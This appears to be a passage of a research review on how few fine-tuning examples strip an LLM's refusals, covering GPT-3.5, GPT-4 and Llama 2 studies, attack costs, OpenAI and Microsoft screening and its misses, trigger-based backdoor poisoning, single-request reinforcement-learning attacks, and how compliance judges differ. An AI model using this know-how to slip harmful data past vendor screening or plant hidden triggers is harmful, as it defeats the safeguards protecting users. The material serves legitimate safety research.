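The 15 examples come from an experiment on targeted misinformation. Pelrine and colleagues tested whether a customer could give GPT-4 a hidden bias against a public figure, Hillary Clinton. They wrote questions about her with hostile, conspiratorial answers and trained the model on 15, 30 or 60 of these pairs. Then they asked it 20 ordinary questions about her career and had another version of GPT-4 rate each answer as positive, neutral or negative.

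| Biased examples | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| 15 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 0% | 95% |

An aligned model would not refuse any of the 20 questions. The untuned GPT-4 also answered them, but more favourably. The experiment measured what the model said about one person, so it does not show how many examples GPT-4 needs before it answers harmful requests in general.

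Fifteen examples is a low estimate, even as a finding about misinformation. With 15 examples, the number of negative answers rose from one to six out of 20, and 12 were still positive. The model became uniformly hostile only with 30 examples.

Another of their experiments is closer to a test of refusals. GPT-4 normally declines to give out private email addresses. Pelrine and colleagues trained it on a set that included ten questions about a named person's address, each with the true address as the reply. When they then asked for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who were not in the training data, the model no longer declined to answer. Ten of its answers were correct, but eight of those were easy to guess from the person's name and domain, so the model may have revealed little that it had memorised. Ten examples were enough to weaken one narrow refusal, which is different from weakening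 refusals in general.

Their GPT-4 experiments didn't show how many harmful examples it takes to remove refusals, because OpenAI's filter blocked both datasets they submitted, one with 10 harmful examples and one with 100. Their evidence that fine-tuning can weaken GPT-4's general refusals comes from harmless training data, so it doesn't show the number either. Everything known about that number for GPT-4 comes from Zhan and colleagues' tests on 59 requests.

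### What the training cost

Reports of these experiments often quote two prices, less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 and less than $245 for GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 price covers only OpenAI's charge for one training run with ten examples, while the GPT-4 price covers a much larger set of examples and includes the labour of making it, so the difference has little to do with the models.

OpenAI billed by the token, and it charged for every token again in each epoch:

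cost = tokens in the file × epochs × price per token

OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* of August 2023 lists a training price of $0.008 per thousand tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gives the example of a 100,000-token file trained for three epochs at a cost of $2.40. At that rate, $0.20 buys 25,000 tokens, enough to train on ten examples of 500 tokens each for five epochs. Each example could then be a few paragraphs long, so the $0.20 figure from Qi and colleagues is easy to believe. It does not include the time they spent checking the examples by hand.

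Zhan and colleagues' costs have four parts. The assistants spent about an hour writing their 78 requests, at $17 an hour. The team scaled this cost up to $135 to cover the requests they had taken from the public set. For generating and sorting the replies, they give unit prices and a combined total. Having a commercial service sort 539 replies at $0.08 each costs about $43. Together with the $135, that leaves about $2 of their $180 subtotal for the computer time to generate the replies, or about 17 minutes at their quoted rate.

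The fourth part is the fine-tuning. The 340 pairs contained 87,743 tokens. Zhan and colleagues do not put the number of epochs into their calculation, but their totals fit three:

87,743 × 3 = 263,229 tokens

263,229 × $0.008 / 1,000 ≈ $2.11 for GPT-3.5

Their own figure for the GPT-3.5 run is $2.10. They assumed fine-tuning GPT-4 would cost 30 times as much, the ratio between the two models' prices for ordinary use, because OpenAI had no public price for it. This gives $0.24 per thousand tokens and about $63 for the GPT-4 run.

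| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing the requests | $135 |
| Generating the replies | about $2 |
| Sorting the replies | about $43 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-4 | about $63 |
| Total | about $243 |

Zhan and colleagues misprint the GPT-3.5 price as $0.080 per thousand tokens. OpenAI's announcement confirms that it was $0.008. With the misprinted price, the GPT-3.5 run would have cost $21 and the GPT-4 run more than $600, and neither fits their totals. Their assumed GPT-4 price of $0.24 is also 30 times $0.008.

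OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* later listed a GPT-4 price of $90 per million training tokens ($0.09 per thousand), well under half of what Zhan and colleagues had assumed. At that price, the same run would have cost about $24 and the whole project about $204.

Preparing the data made up about three-quarters of the original bill, and at the later price it would make up nearly nine-tenths. The number of examples therefore affects the cost mainly because someone has to write and sort them. If 34 examples do almost as well as 340, the total bill falls to roughly a tenth, or about $20. Anyone who finds suitable examples ready-made, as Qi and colleagues did, pays almost nothing beyond the training charge. Money was no real barrier at these prices, and the main obstacle was OpenAI's screening.

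### OpenAI's screening and its response

OpenAI said from the start that it would screen customers' training files with its Moderation API, a tool that labels harmful text, and a second system based on GPT-4. As far as Qi and colleagues knew, neither affected their experiments. The service accepted all 100 of their openly harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues then ran the same examples through several detectors. The Moderation API flagged 17 of the 100 requests and 21 of the replies. Of two widely used tools for finding abusive language, Perspective API flagged 4 requests and 17 replies, and Detoxify flagged 6 requests and 27 replies. The researchers' own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the top score for harm, so a model that OpenAI already had could recognise all of them when given the policy and a scoring scale. Qi and colleagues suppose that OpenAI had set its filter to be much more cautious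 about rejecting a customer's file. They also point out that stricter filtering requires the vendor to inspect data that its customers may regard as private or as a trade secret.

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and warned readers that OpenAI might change the service. Zhan and colleagues also reported their results to OpenAI, which responded with a set of mitigations. When Zhan's team repeated its procedure, the service blocked certain harmful requests, but the team's own training examples still passed at the time of writing. When Pelrine and colleagues tried the same training file a little later, OpenAI's filter blocked it.

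OpenAI's screening was uneven at the time of Pelrine and colleagues' experiments. The service refused to train GPT-4 on their sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples but trained GPT-3.5 on examples from the same collection. Pelrine and colleagues report a similar difference for two datasets about private email addresses. Other researchers had successfully used them on GPT-3.5, but the filter blocked them for GPT-4.

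Qi and colleagues ran their experiments before OpenAI tightened its filter, and Zhan and colleagues ran theirs while OpenAI was tightening it. Their results show how readily the model changed once training began, but are little evidence of whether a customer could get the same training a few months later. The filter also helps to explain why no one has measured the full curve for GPT-4, since a researcher who wanted to train it on 5, 10 and 20 plainly harmful examples would have needed OpenAI to accept the files.

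Besides screening, a vendor can mix safe examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training file. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, varying the number of safe examples while keeping the 100 harmful examples and five epochs fixed.

| Safe examples added to 100 harmful ones | Harmfulness rate | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 4.82 |
| 10 | 72.1% | 4.03 |
| 50 | 26.4% | 2.11 |
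| 100 | 23.0% | 2.00 |

Adding fifty safe examples removed most of the effect of the 100 harmful ones, and fifty more hardly helped. The model still gave a reply with the top harm score to nearly a quarter of the requests, compared with nine in ten without the safe examples and 1.8% before any fine-tuning. The effect of 100 harmful examples therefore depends on what else is in the file. A vendor could add safe examples to every customer's file without asking, and the customer would have no way to undo it.

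### Screening by vendors today

Vendors now check for harmful content at more than one point. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, evaluates the training data before a job begins. If it detects harmful content above a set level of severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of harm it found and does not charge for the job. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful replies before the customer can use it. Because this second check tests the model's behavior, it can catch problems caused by training data that passed the first check.

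OpenAI states in *Safety checks* that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. If an experimenter repeated the 2023 studies under such checks, OpenAI might reject the training file, or it might train the model and then withhold it.

These checks may also reject harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer on OpenAI's developer forum says the service rejected a training file as unsafe for several GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, although the customer considered it harmless and GPT-3.5 had accepted it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer describes a model that failed OpenAI's tests after training on data that had passed before with identical settings. A forum reply attributed a fix to an OpenAI update. Both accounts are one-sided, and outsiders can't verify them. If they are accurate, the verdict on a file has depended on the model and the date, which would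 make it hard for researchers to compare runs made through the service even when they hold everything else constant.

A check that catches openly harmful examples can still miss other attacks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that harmful training data can look innocuous and that a fine-tuned model can behave well under evaluation and badly afterwards. Pelrine and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's filter caught their plainly harmful datasets but failed to stop most of their attempts. Vendors' published descriptions explain which checks they run but not how often those checks miss harmful files or wrongly reject harmless ones, so it's difficult to say how much the screening has improved.

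Files made up of direct pairs of a harmful request and a compliant reply have become harder to use. The counts of 10, 34, 100 and 340 all refer to such pairs. Qi and colleagues' judge detected every such pair in 2023, and vendors have had good reason to block them since. The published numbers are therefore best read as measurements of how easily the models change. They are a poor guide to how many examples a customer would need to get past a vendor's defences today, or whether any number would be enough.

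### Prices and availability

Fine-tuning became cheaper before OpenAI began to withdraw it. OpenAI recommended that customers replace GPT-4 with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which it described as three times cheaper to train. By that ratio, training on Zhan and colleagues' 263,229 tokens would have cost about $8. OpenAI no longer always charges by the token. Its 2026 price list gives a training price of $100 per hour for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, so a customer can't work out the cost from the number of examples alone.

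OpenAI is retiring the models used in the 2023 experiments. Qi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both used the June 13, 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI shut down on September 13, 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. Customers could no longer fine-tune that version after the shutdown, so exact repeats of the GPT-3.5 experiments became impossible well before OpenAI decided to close the fine-tuning service. OpenAI scheduled the remaining fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026, along with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Pelrine and colleagues used as their baseline.

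OpenAI plans to shut down their successors (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both) on January 14, 2027, along with any fine-tuned copies. It closed the fine-tuning service to new users in May 2026 and, in July, to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI told developers that its newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

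Microsoft announced that it would keep fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini available for longer to current customers of its own service. It gave others until March 31, 2026 to join them. A research group with such an account could still fine-tune a hosted OpenAI model on training sets of several sizes, but only if Microsoft agreed to exempt its files from screening. OpenAI could run the same experiments on any of its models, including those it has never opened to fine-tuning.

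## Comparisons that vary the amount of training and the kind of data

Training on more harmful examples often also means taking more gradient steps, so comparing set sizes doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples. It doesn't isolate the effect of the harmful content either, because fine-tuning on any data can weaken a model's refusals. Some experiments come closer to separating these causes by repeating the same examples more often, using harmless data, or mixing the harmful examples into a much larger set.

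### Counting gradient steps

The number of gradient steps in a training run is

steps = epochs × ⌈N / B⌉

where N is the number of examples, B is the batch size, and the brackets mean rounding up, because a partly filled batch still produces an update. The settings that Qi and Yang's groups report for Llama 2 give these totals:

| Run | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Examples shown, counting repeats |
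|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 7B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Qi and colleagues, 7B | 50 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 250 |
| Qi and colleagues, 7B | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Yang and colleagues, 7B | 100 | 128 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Yang and colleagues, 13B | 100 | 128 | 15 | 15 | 1,500 |

In Qi and colleagues' runs, the number of training steps is proportional to the number of examples. In Yang and colleagues' runs, any set of up to 128 examples fits in one batch, so each epoch takes one step. If they trained the 13-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on every set, the runs with 50 and 100 examples both took 15 steps, and extra updates cannot explain the rise in the violation rate from 93.0% to 99.5%. On the same assumption, 500 examples would have taken 60 steps and 2,000 would have taken 240.

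Steps also differ in size. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for the harmful examples, five times the rate that Yang and colleagues used. With AdamW, the optimiser in Qi and colleagues' runs, the learning rate largely determines how far each weight moves in a step. Multiplying steps by learning rate therefore gives a crude measure of how far training could move the model:

10 examples (Qi and colleagues): 5 × 0.00005 = 0.00025

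100 examples (Yang and colleagues, 7B): 25 × 0.00001 = 0.00025

By this measure, two runs on the same 7-billion-parameter model, one with ten examples and the other with a hundred, had the same amount of training. The model trained on ten examples gave replies with the top harm score to 50.0% of requests, and the one trained on a hundred answered 98.5%. The first study's stricter count, which included only replies with the top score, probably explains about half of that gap, since Yang and colleagues' annotators gave the top grade to 76% of the 13-billion-parameter model's replies. The rest of the gap suggests that more examples, or better ones, help even when the amount of training is similar. The evidence is weak because the two groups also used different examples and test requests, and the calculation assumes that their optimisers behaved alike.

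### More passes through the same examples

Qi and colleagues repeated their 100-example run with different numbers of epochs and found that the result was "not sensitive to the number of epochs". This fits their Llama 2 results, where the harmfulness rate was about 80% with both 50 and 100 examples, although the 100-example run had twice as many steps.

With only ten examples, the number of epochs can matter a great deal. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on ten examples with no overtly harmful text, and its harmfulness rate was 7.3% after 3 epochs, 49.1% after 5 and 87.3% after 10. The examples were the same each time, so their number cannot explain the 80-point increase. OpenAI did not disclose the batch size, but at any fixed batch size, 10 epochs take 3.3 times as many steps as 3. Testing only at 3 epochs would have made these ten examples seem nearly harmless.

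Llama 2 changed sooner on the same set. Its harmfulness rate was 54.2% after 3 epochs, 72.1% after 5 and 68.2% after 10. With a batch size of 10, each epoch was one update, so after three updates the model gave replies with the top harm score to more than half of the test requests. The next seven updates added only 14 percentage points.

The published rates for ten openly harmful examples, 50.0% for Llama 2 and 88.8% for GPT-3.5, come from runs of 5 epochs. Llama 2's rate might have been higher with more epochs, so it is a poor estimate of the highest rate that ten examples can produce.

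### Harmless data as a control

Fine-tuning on harmless data shows how much a model's refusals weaken when the training doesn't teach it to comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images, after connecting the model to an image encoder.

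| Harmless training set | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The harmfulness rate rose in all five cases. Fine-tuning on ordinary data therefore removes some refusals, and researchers who train only on harmful examples will attribute that loss to the examples' content. The starting rates differ slightly because Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each dataset.

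Training Llama 2 on the harmless Alpaca data produced a harmfulness rate of 16.1%, about a third of the rate from the ten harmful examples, despite far more training. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples. If Qi and colleagues used all of them, one epoch at their batch size of 128 took 407 steps, compared with 5 steps for the ten harmful examples. The learning rate was lower, at 0.00002, but steps multiplied by learning rate still comes to about 0.008, more than thirty times the figure for the harmful run.

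A proper control for the run in which GPT-3.5 gained 87 percentage points from ten harmful examples would use ten harmless examples and the same number of steps. The 26-point gain with Alpaca doesn't show how much of that increase came from fine-tuning as such. The control would involve much less training than the Alpaca run, so the loss of refusals would probably be smaller, but a higher learning rate and smaller batches could increase it.

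Qi and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size when fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, raising the learning rate to 0.00005 and trying batches of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies. Halving the batch size doubles the number of steps in an epoch, but the extra steps alone don't seem to explain the effect, because adding epochs also adds steps and did not reliably increase harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that too many passes make the model worse at answering in general, including harmful requests, and that small batches do more damage because their updates are less stable.

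The harmless sets also weakened some kinds of refusal more than others. In both models, and with every harmless set, requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among those where safety fell most. Qi and colleagues think the developers' safety data may have covered these categories less well, or the models' original training text may be responsible.

The effect of harmless training data also depends on which examples are chosen. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected harmless examples resembling harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on them weakens safety. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tend to have the worst effects. Alpaca's 16.1% therefore can't be treated as a fixed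 background level and subtracted from the result of every harmful run.

The examples don't need to contain openly harmful text to have a large effect. On Llama 2, the ten examples without such text produced a harmfulness rate of 72.1% after 5 epochs, compared with 50.0% for ten openly harmful examples with the same learning rate and batch size. Some of that difference may come from the test, because Qi and colleagues framed the test requests the same way as the training examples. Still, it appears that training a model to comply can remove refusals without showing it any harmful answers, and that general training on useful tasks removes them much more slowly.

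### Count against share

A hundred harmful examples hidden in a training set make up 10% of it if the set has 1,000 examples, but 0.1% if it has 100,000. A large harmless dataset protects the model if the effect depends on the share of harmful examples, but offers little protection if it depends on their number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of three kinds of example:

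- harmless requests with ordinary answers
- harmful requests with refusals
- harmful requests containing the trigger, with compliant answers (the poisoned samples)

Each training set contained as many refusals as poisoned samples, and the rest were harmless examples. Each run lasted one epoch with batches of 32. Success was the share of harmful requests that the model answered when the trigger was present.

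The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference when the poisoned samples were spread through it at random. Souly and colleagues ran five experiments at each setting and compared the medians. They checked one model trained on 100 poisoned samples out of 1,000 more closely. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and passed every test without it.

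They also fitted a formula to the Llama results:

success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Success stays the same as n grows if 0.86^β × ln n stays the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, so 0.86^β must shrink by the same factor. This takes

ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4

more poisoned samples. A training set a hundred times larger would need only three or four more. The formula is a rough summary, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Taken literally, it never allows success above 86%, which the model just described exceeded.

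GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but needed more poisoned samples than Llama 3.1. Souly and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the size of the model or OpenAI's hidden training method. In a second experiment on GPT-3.5, the trigger made the model reply in German instead of English. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

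Even for backdoors, then, the number of poisoned samples needed is constant only for a given training procedure. Souly and colleagues found more evidence of this when they continued the original training of Pythia, an open-weight model, with a trigger that switched its language. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, so putting the samples in fewer batches wastes some of them.

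That idea may help explain why adding harmless data did so little to weaken the effect of the poisoned samples. With batches of 32, a set of 1,000 examples takes only 32 steps, so 100 poisoned samples average about three to a batch. A set of 100,000 takes 3,125 steps, and nearly every poisoned sample falls in a batch of its own. The poisoned samples make up a smaller share of the larger set, but about three times as many updates include at least one.

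The order of the data also mattered. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning, training on a lot of clean data afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

#### Why a backdoor differs from a general loss of refusals

Souly and colleagues trained the model to keep refusing when the trigger was absent, and it did. The model they examined also became more cautious, refusing 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, compared with 6% before fine-tuning. A model that has lost its refusals in general answers harmful requests without a trigger, so the number of samples needed to plant a backdoor is not an estimate of the number needed to remove refusals.

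The distinction also changes the effect of the other examples in the set. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, once with a trigger in the harmful examples and once without.

| Training on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals | Test requests | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger in training | plain | 23.0% |
| Trigger in the harmful examples | plain | 4.2% |
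| Trigger in the harmful examples | with the trigger | 63.3% |

Without a trigger, half the data teaches the model to comply with harmful requests and half teaches it to refuse them, and the model mostly learns to refuse. A trigger lets the model learn both replies and choose between them based on whether the trigger is present. This is why adding refusals to a fixed 100 harmful examples sharply reduced GPT-3.5's general compliance.

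Adding a few refusals to a small training set can also reduce harmfulness. When Qi and colleagues added three refusals to their ten examples without overtly harmful text, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 87.3% to 43.3%. Adding ten refusals lowered it to 13.0%. With Alpaca, adding 250, 500 or 1,000 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to only about 20% each time.

When the training set also contains refusals, then, the number of harmful examples alone does not determine whether a model generally stops refusing. Adding harmless examples may matter much less, as it did for backdoors, but Souly and colleagues did not test this without a trigger. Halloran's runs with 98% harmless data don't resolve the question, because his harmful examples also contained jailbreak phrasing.

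### Model size

A larger model might need more harmful examples because it has more weights to change, or fewer because larger models generally learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each with models of several sizes.

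They trained every model on 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 (0% to 2%) were harmful and the rest were harmless passages from books. Every run took 6,250 steps (5 epochs with a batch size of 4), so the amount of training stayed fixed as the number of harmful examples changed, unlike in Qi and colleagues' runs. The share of harmful examples still rose with their number, because the total was always 5,000.

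Bowen and colleagues tested the models on 50 harmful requests and scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Some models were less safe to begin with, so they subtracted each model's pre-fine-tuning score from its score after fine-tuning. They estimated how this increase varied with model size, comparing models within the same series and at the same share of harmful data.

Harm scores rose more in larger models. After five epochs, the increase was greater by 0.063 (standard error 0.020) for each unit of the logarithm of the parameter count. If this is the natural logarithm, as the spacing of the charts suggests, the score of a model ten times larger rose by about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale. The difference was already present after one epoch, at 0.037 per unit. The effect is moderate, and because harm was measured after a fixed amount of training, it does not show how many examples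 each size of model needs.

Google's Gemma 2 appeared to show the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that its larger versions were less susceptible after five epochs. But the smallest Gemma 2 was more susceptible than other models of similar size, so the trend could reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually resistant large ones. If the large ones are more resistant, Google may have done something that other developers could copy.

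The main result fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 were no harder to change than smaller ones. It might also help explain why the half-billion-parameter models in *DANGERLENS* still refused most requests after 200 harmful examples, although those models differ from the others in much more than size.

Souly and colleagues found that a model's size had little effect on how many poisoned documents it took to plant a backdoor during its original training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents to make them produce gibberish in response to a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. Bigger models may learn more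 from each poisoned document, which would offset the extra clean text.

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same mixtures, and both models learned what they call moderate amounts of harmful behaviour. The GPT-4 result adds to the evidence from Zhan and colleagues, who tested their model on 59 requests. It doesn't lower Zhan and colleagues' estimate of about 30 examples, because a moderate increase in harmful behaviour is well short of removing refusals.

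### Fewer than ten examples

The supervised experiments by Qi, Pelrine, and Asif and Amiri all start at ten harmful examples. The smallest reported training set comes from a reinforcement learning experiment.

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, report that training on a single request weakened the safety of 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Microsoft, where the researchers work, stresses in a blog post (2026) that the request was fairly mild and mentioned no violence or illegal activity. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 13% of requests in SORRY-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harm, before this training and 93% after it. The requests it complied with after training included some in categories far from the subject of the training request.

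The trained model's results on four other tests depended on how each test judged success. The original model scored about 0% on all four. The trained model scored between 91% and 96% on three of them but only 46% on StrongREJECT, which rose to 61% after training on a larger set of requests. Russinovich and colleagues also scored all 15 models by multiplying each one's success rate by the share of its ordinary abilities that it kept. The average score was 79% with one request and only slightly higher, 81%, with many.

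They also tested the effect of set size on three of the models by repeatedly halving the set of requests until one was left, retraining each time. The method remained effective at every size. This series is much finer than those in the supervised studies, which used three or four sizes.

Russinovich and colleagues trained a model on a single request, but that request provided much more training than one supervised example would. Each time the model saw the request, it wrote eight replies without being given a target reply. Another model scored them, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. Runs with a single request typically lasted 1 to 10 epochs, so they used at least 8 to 80 scored replies. The scoring model also judged what counted as a compliant answer, so its scores supplied much of the information that a supervised dataset would have to contain.

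The result therefore does not reduce the minimum for supervised training from ten examples to one. But it shows that a model can lose refusals across many categories without being trained on examples from them, and that a single request can be enough to start from.

*Safety at One Shot* used a single safe example to restore refusals in models that had been fine-tuned on 100 harmful ones. Safe examples written by different language models worked almost equally well, with compliance rates only one or two percentage points apart, so the exact wording of the refusal seems to matter little. If one safe example can have such a large effect, fewer than ten harmful examples could plausibly weaken refusals considerably. But restoring refusals may take fewer examples than removing them, because the repaired models had already learned to refuse during their original alignment and the harmful examples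 may only have suppressed that behaviour.

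## How compliance was measured and where the results level off

Qi et al., Yang et al., Zhan et al. and Lermen et al. each used a different judge to decide whether a reply complied with a harmful request. Fine-tuned models often give replies that are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, such as an apology followed by an answer, so the choice of judge can change a compliance rate by twenty percentage points or more.

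### One reply under four judges

Suppose a developer trains a chat model never to reveal how a novel ends, and someone then fine-tunes it to reveal endings. A user asks who the murderer is in a detective story. The model says that it is sorry and would hate to spoil the book, but that if the user insists, it was a member of the family. The reply starts like a refusal and then gives part of the answer.

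| Study | What counts as compliance | Likely verdict on this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4 gives the reply a score of 5 out of 5 | Not compliant |
| Yang and colleagues | The reply answers the question, according to a word filter and then a person | Compliant, if it reaches the person |
| Zhan and colleagues | A person labels the reply fully or partially harmful | Compliant |
| Lermen and colleagues | The reply contains no stock refusal phrase, and a person finds no refusal that the search missed | Not compliant |

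If a model answered every request this way, Qi's group would report a harmfulness rate of 0% and Zhan's group a success rate of 100%. Lermen's group would probably report that the model refused everything, because its search would flag the apology and its reviewer only added refusals to those the search found. Yang's group checked manually for such replies, so it would probably count them as answers.

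Qi and colleagues' judge scores each reply from 1 to 5. A reply gets a 1 if it declines and a 2 if it offers only a warning or general remarks. It gets a 3 if it engages with the request without precautions but contains nothing glaringly inappropriate, a 4 if it contains clearly forbidden content without directly fulfilling the request, and a 5 if it fulfils the request completely. The invented reply would probably get a 3 or a 4. Only a 5 counts towards the harmfulness rate, so the invented reply would affect that rate in the same way as a flat refusal.

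### How reliable the judges are

Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of four members of their own team. The four first rated the same 100 replies and discussed their disagreements, then rated another 100 each. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the people and GPT-4 was 0.539 on the five-point scale and 0.792 when replies were classified only as harmful or not, using a score of 3 as the cutoff. Among the four people, kappa was 0.607 before the discussion and 0.706 after it.

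GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable judge of whether a reply was harmful, but the harmfulness rate depends on the cutoff between scores of 4 and 5, for which the paper gives no agreement figure. All the replies in the comparison came from GPT-3.5, so it did not check how well GPT-4 judged replies from Llama 2.

Word matching takes less compute but is less reliable. Qi and colleagues scored their GPT-3.5 replies again with a list of 49 words and phrases typical of refusals, counting a reply as compliant if it contained none of them. They also ran the replies through OpenAI's Moderation API.

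| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 score of 5 | No phrase from the list | Flagged by the Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 77.0% | 10.3% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.0% | 8.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 90.9% | 10.3% |
| Alpaca (harmless data), one epoch | 31.8% | 44.5% | 1.8% |

The Moderation API mainly detects toxic or explicit language, which a calm, complete answer to a harmful request may not contain. Someone who used it to judge compliance would therefore conclude that harmful fine-tuning had little effect.

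The word list misclassified replies in both directions. One test request was for a forum post promoting a supposedly foolproof betting strategy, and the model wrote about responsible gambling instead. The post contained no refusal phrase, so the list counted it as compliant, but GPT-4 gave it a 1. The list also counted some replies that fully answered harmful requests as refusals because they contained the word "illegal", in one case in a closing disclaimer.

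The direction of the word list's error depends on what the model was trained on. The list counted 39 fewer compliant replies than GPT-4 did after training on ten harmful examples, but 42 more after training on Alpaca, so no fixed correction can repair a word-matching score.

Whether GPT-3.5 had levelled off also depends on the judge. Nearly all the change in GPT-4's scores came with the first ten examples, but compliance measured by the word list was still rising between 50 and 100. The gap between the judges shrank from 39 replies at 10 examples to 23 at 50 and 3 at 100. One possible reason is that the first ten examples trained the model to answer, and the rest trained it to stop apologising and adding disclaimers.

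That explanation fits Zhan and colleagues' smallest run on GPT-4, where the model's answers contained more language discouraging the user than in the larger runs. It does not fully explain Pelrine's plainly worded test, in which GPT-3.5 probably still refused many requests after ten examples.

### Why Llama 2 levels off near 80% in one study and near 100% in another

After 100 harmful examples, the compliance rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was 80.0% in Qi and colleagues' study and 98.5% in Yang and colleagues'. Model size can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same model. In Qi and colleagues' study, the rate was already 80.3% after 50 examples, so it seems to have levelled off at about 80%.

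Too little training is also an unlikely cause. Qi's run had ten times as much training as Yang's, measured by gradient steps multiplied by learning rate, and changing the number of epochs made little difference. Qi's group also tried LoRA, and with the best settings it found, the rate was 80.6%. Two other methods that train small added components reached 67.6% and 42.4%, so the choice of method can lower the rate, but neither LoRA nor the original method got beyond about 80%.

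The judge accounts for a good deal of the difference, and the published averages show roughly how much. After 100 examples, 264 of the 330 replies scored 5, and the mean score of all 330 was 4.54. The other 66 replies therefore had a total score of about

330 × 4.54 − 264 × 5 ≈ 178

Each of the 66 replies scored between 1 and 4. Between 10 and 43 of them must have scored 1 or 2 to reach that total, so between 287 and 320 of the 330 replies scored 3 or more. If Qi's group had counted every reply that scored 3 or more, instead of only those that scored 5, it would have reported a rate between 87% and 97%. This would close between 7 and 17 points of the 18.5-point gap, with the same model, training and test requests.

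Counting only the annotators' top grade would likewise lower Yang and colleagues' figure, to 76% for the larger Llama 2 model. This is close to Qi's 80.0%, but partly by coincidence, because Yang's annotators graded how harmful a reply was, whereas a 5 from Qi's judge means that the reply completely fulfils the request.

The test requests also differed. Yang's came from sets of short questions averaging 11 or 12 words. Qi and colleagues altered some of theirs to demand more, such as step-by-step instructions with website links or an essay with citations. A small model might try to comply with such a request but answer too poorly to get the top score. However, Yang's test used only categories of harm absent from the training data, which should have made high compliance harder to reach.

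Qi and colleagues also tested their models on the public set of 520 harmful instructions, using the word list as the judge.

| Model after 100 harmful examples | Qi's own test, GPT-4 score of 5 | Public set, word list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.8% | 85.0% |
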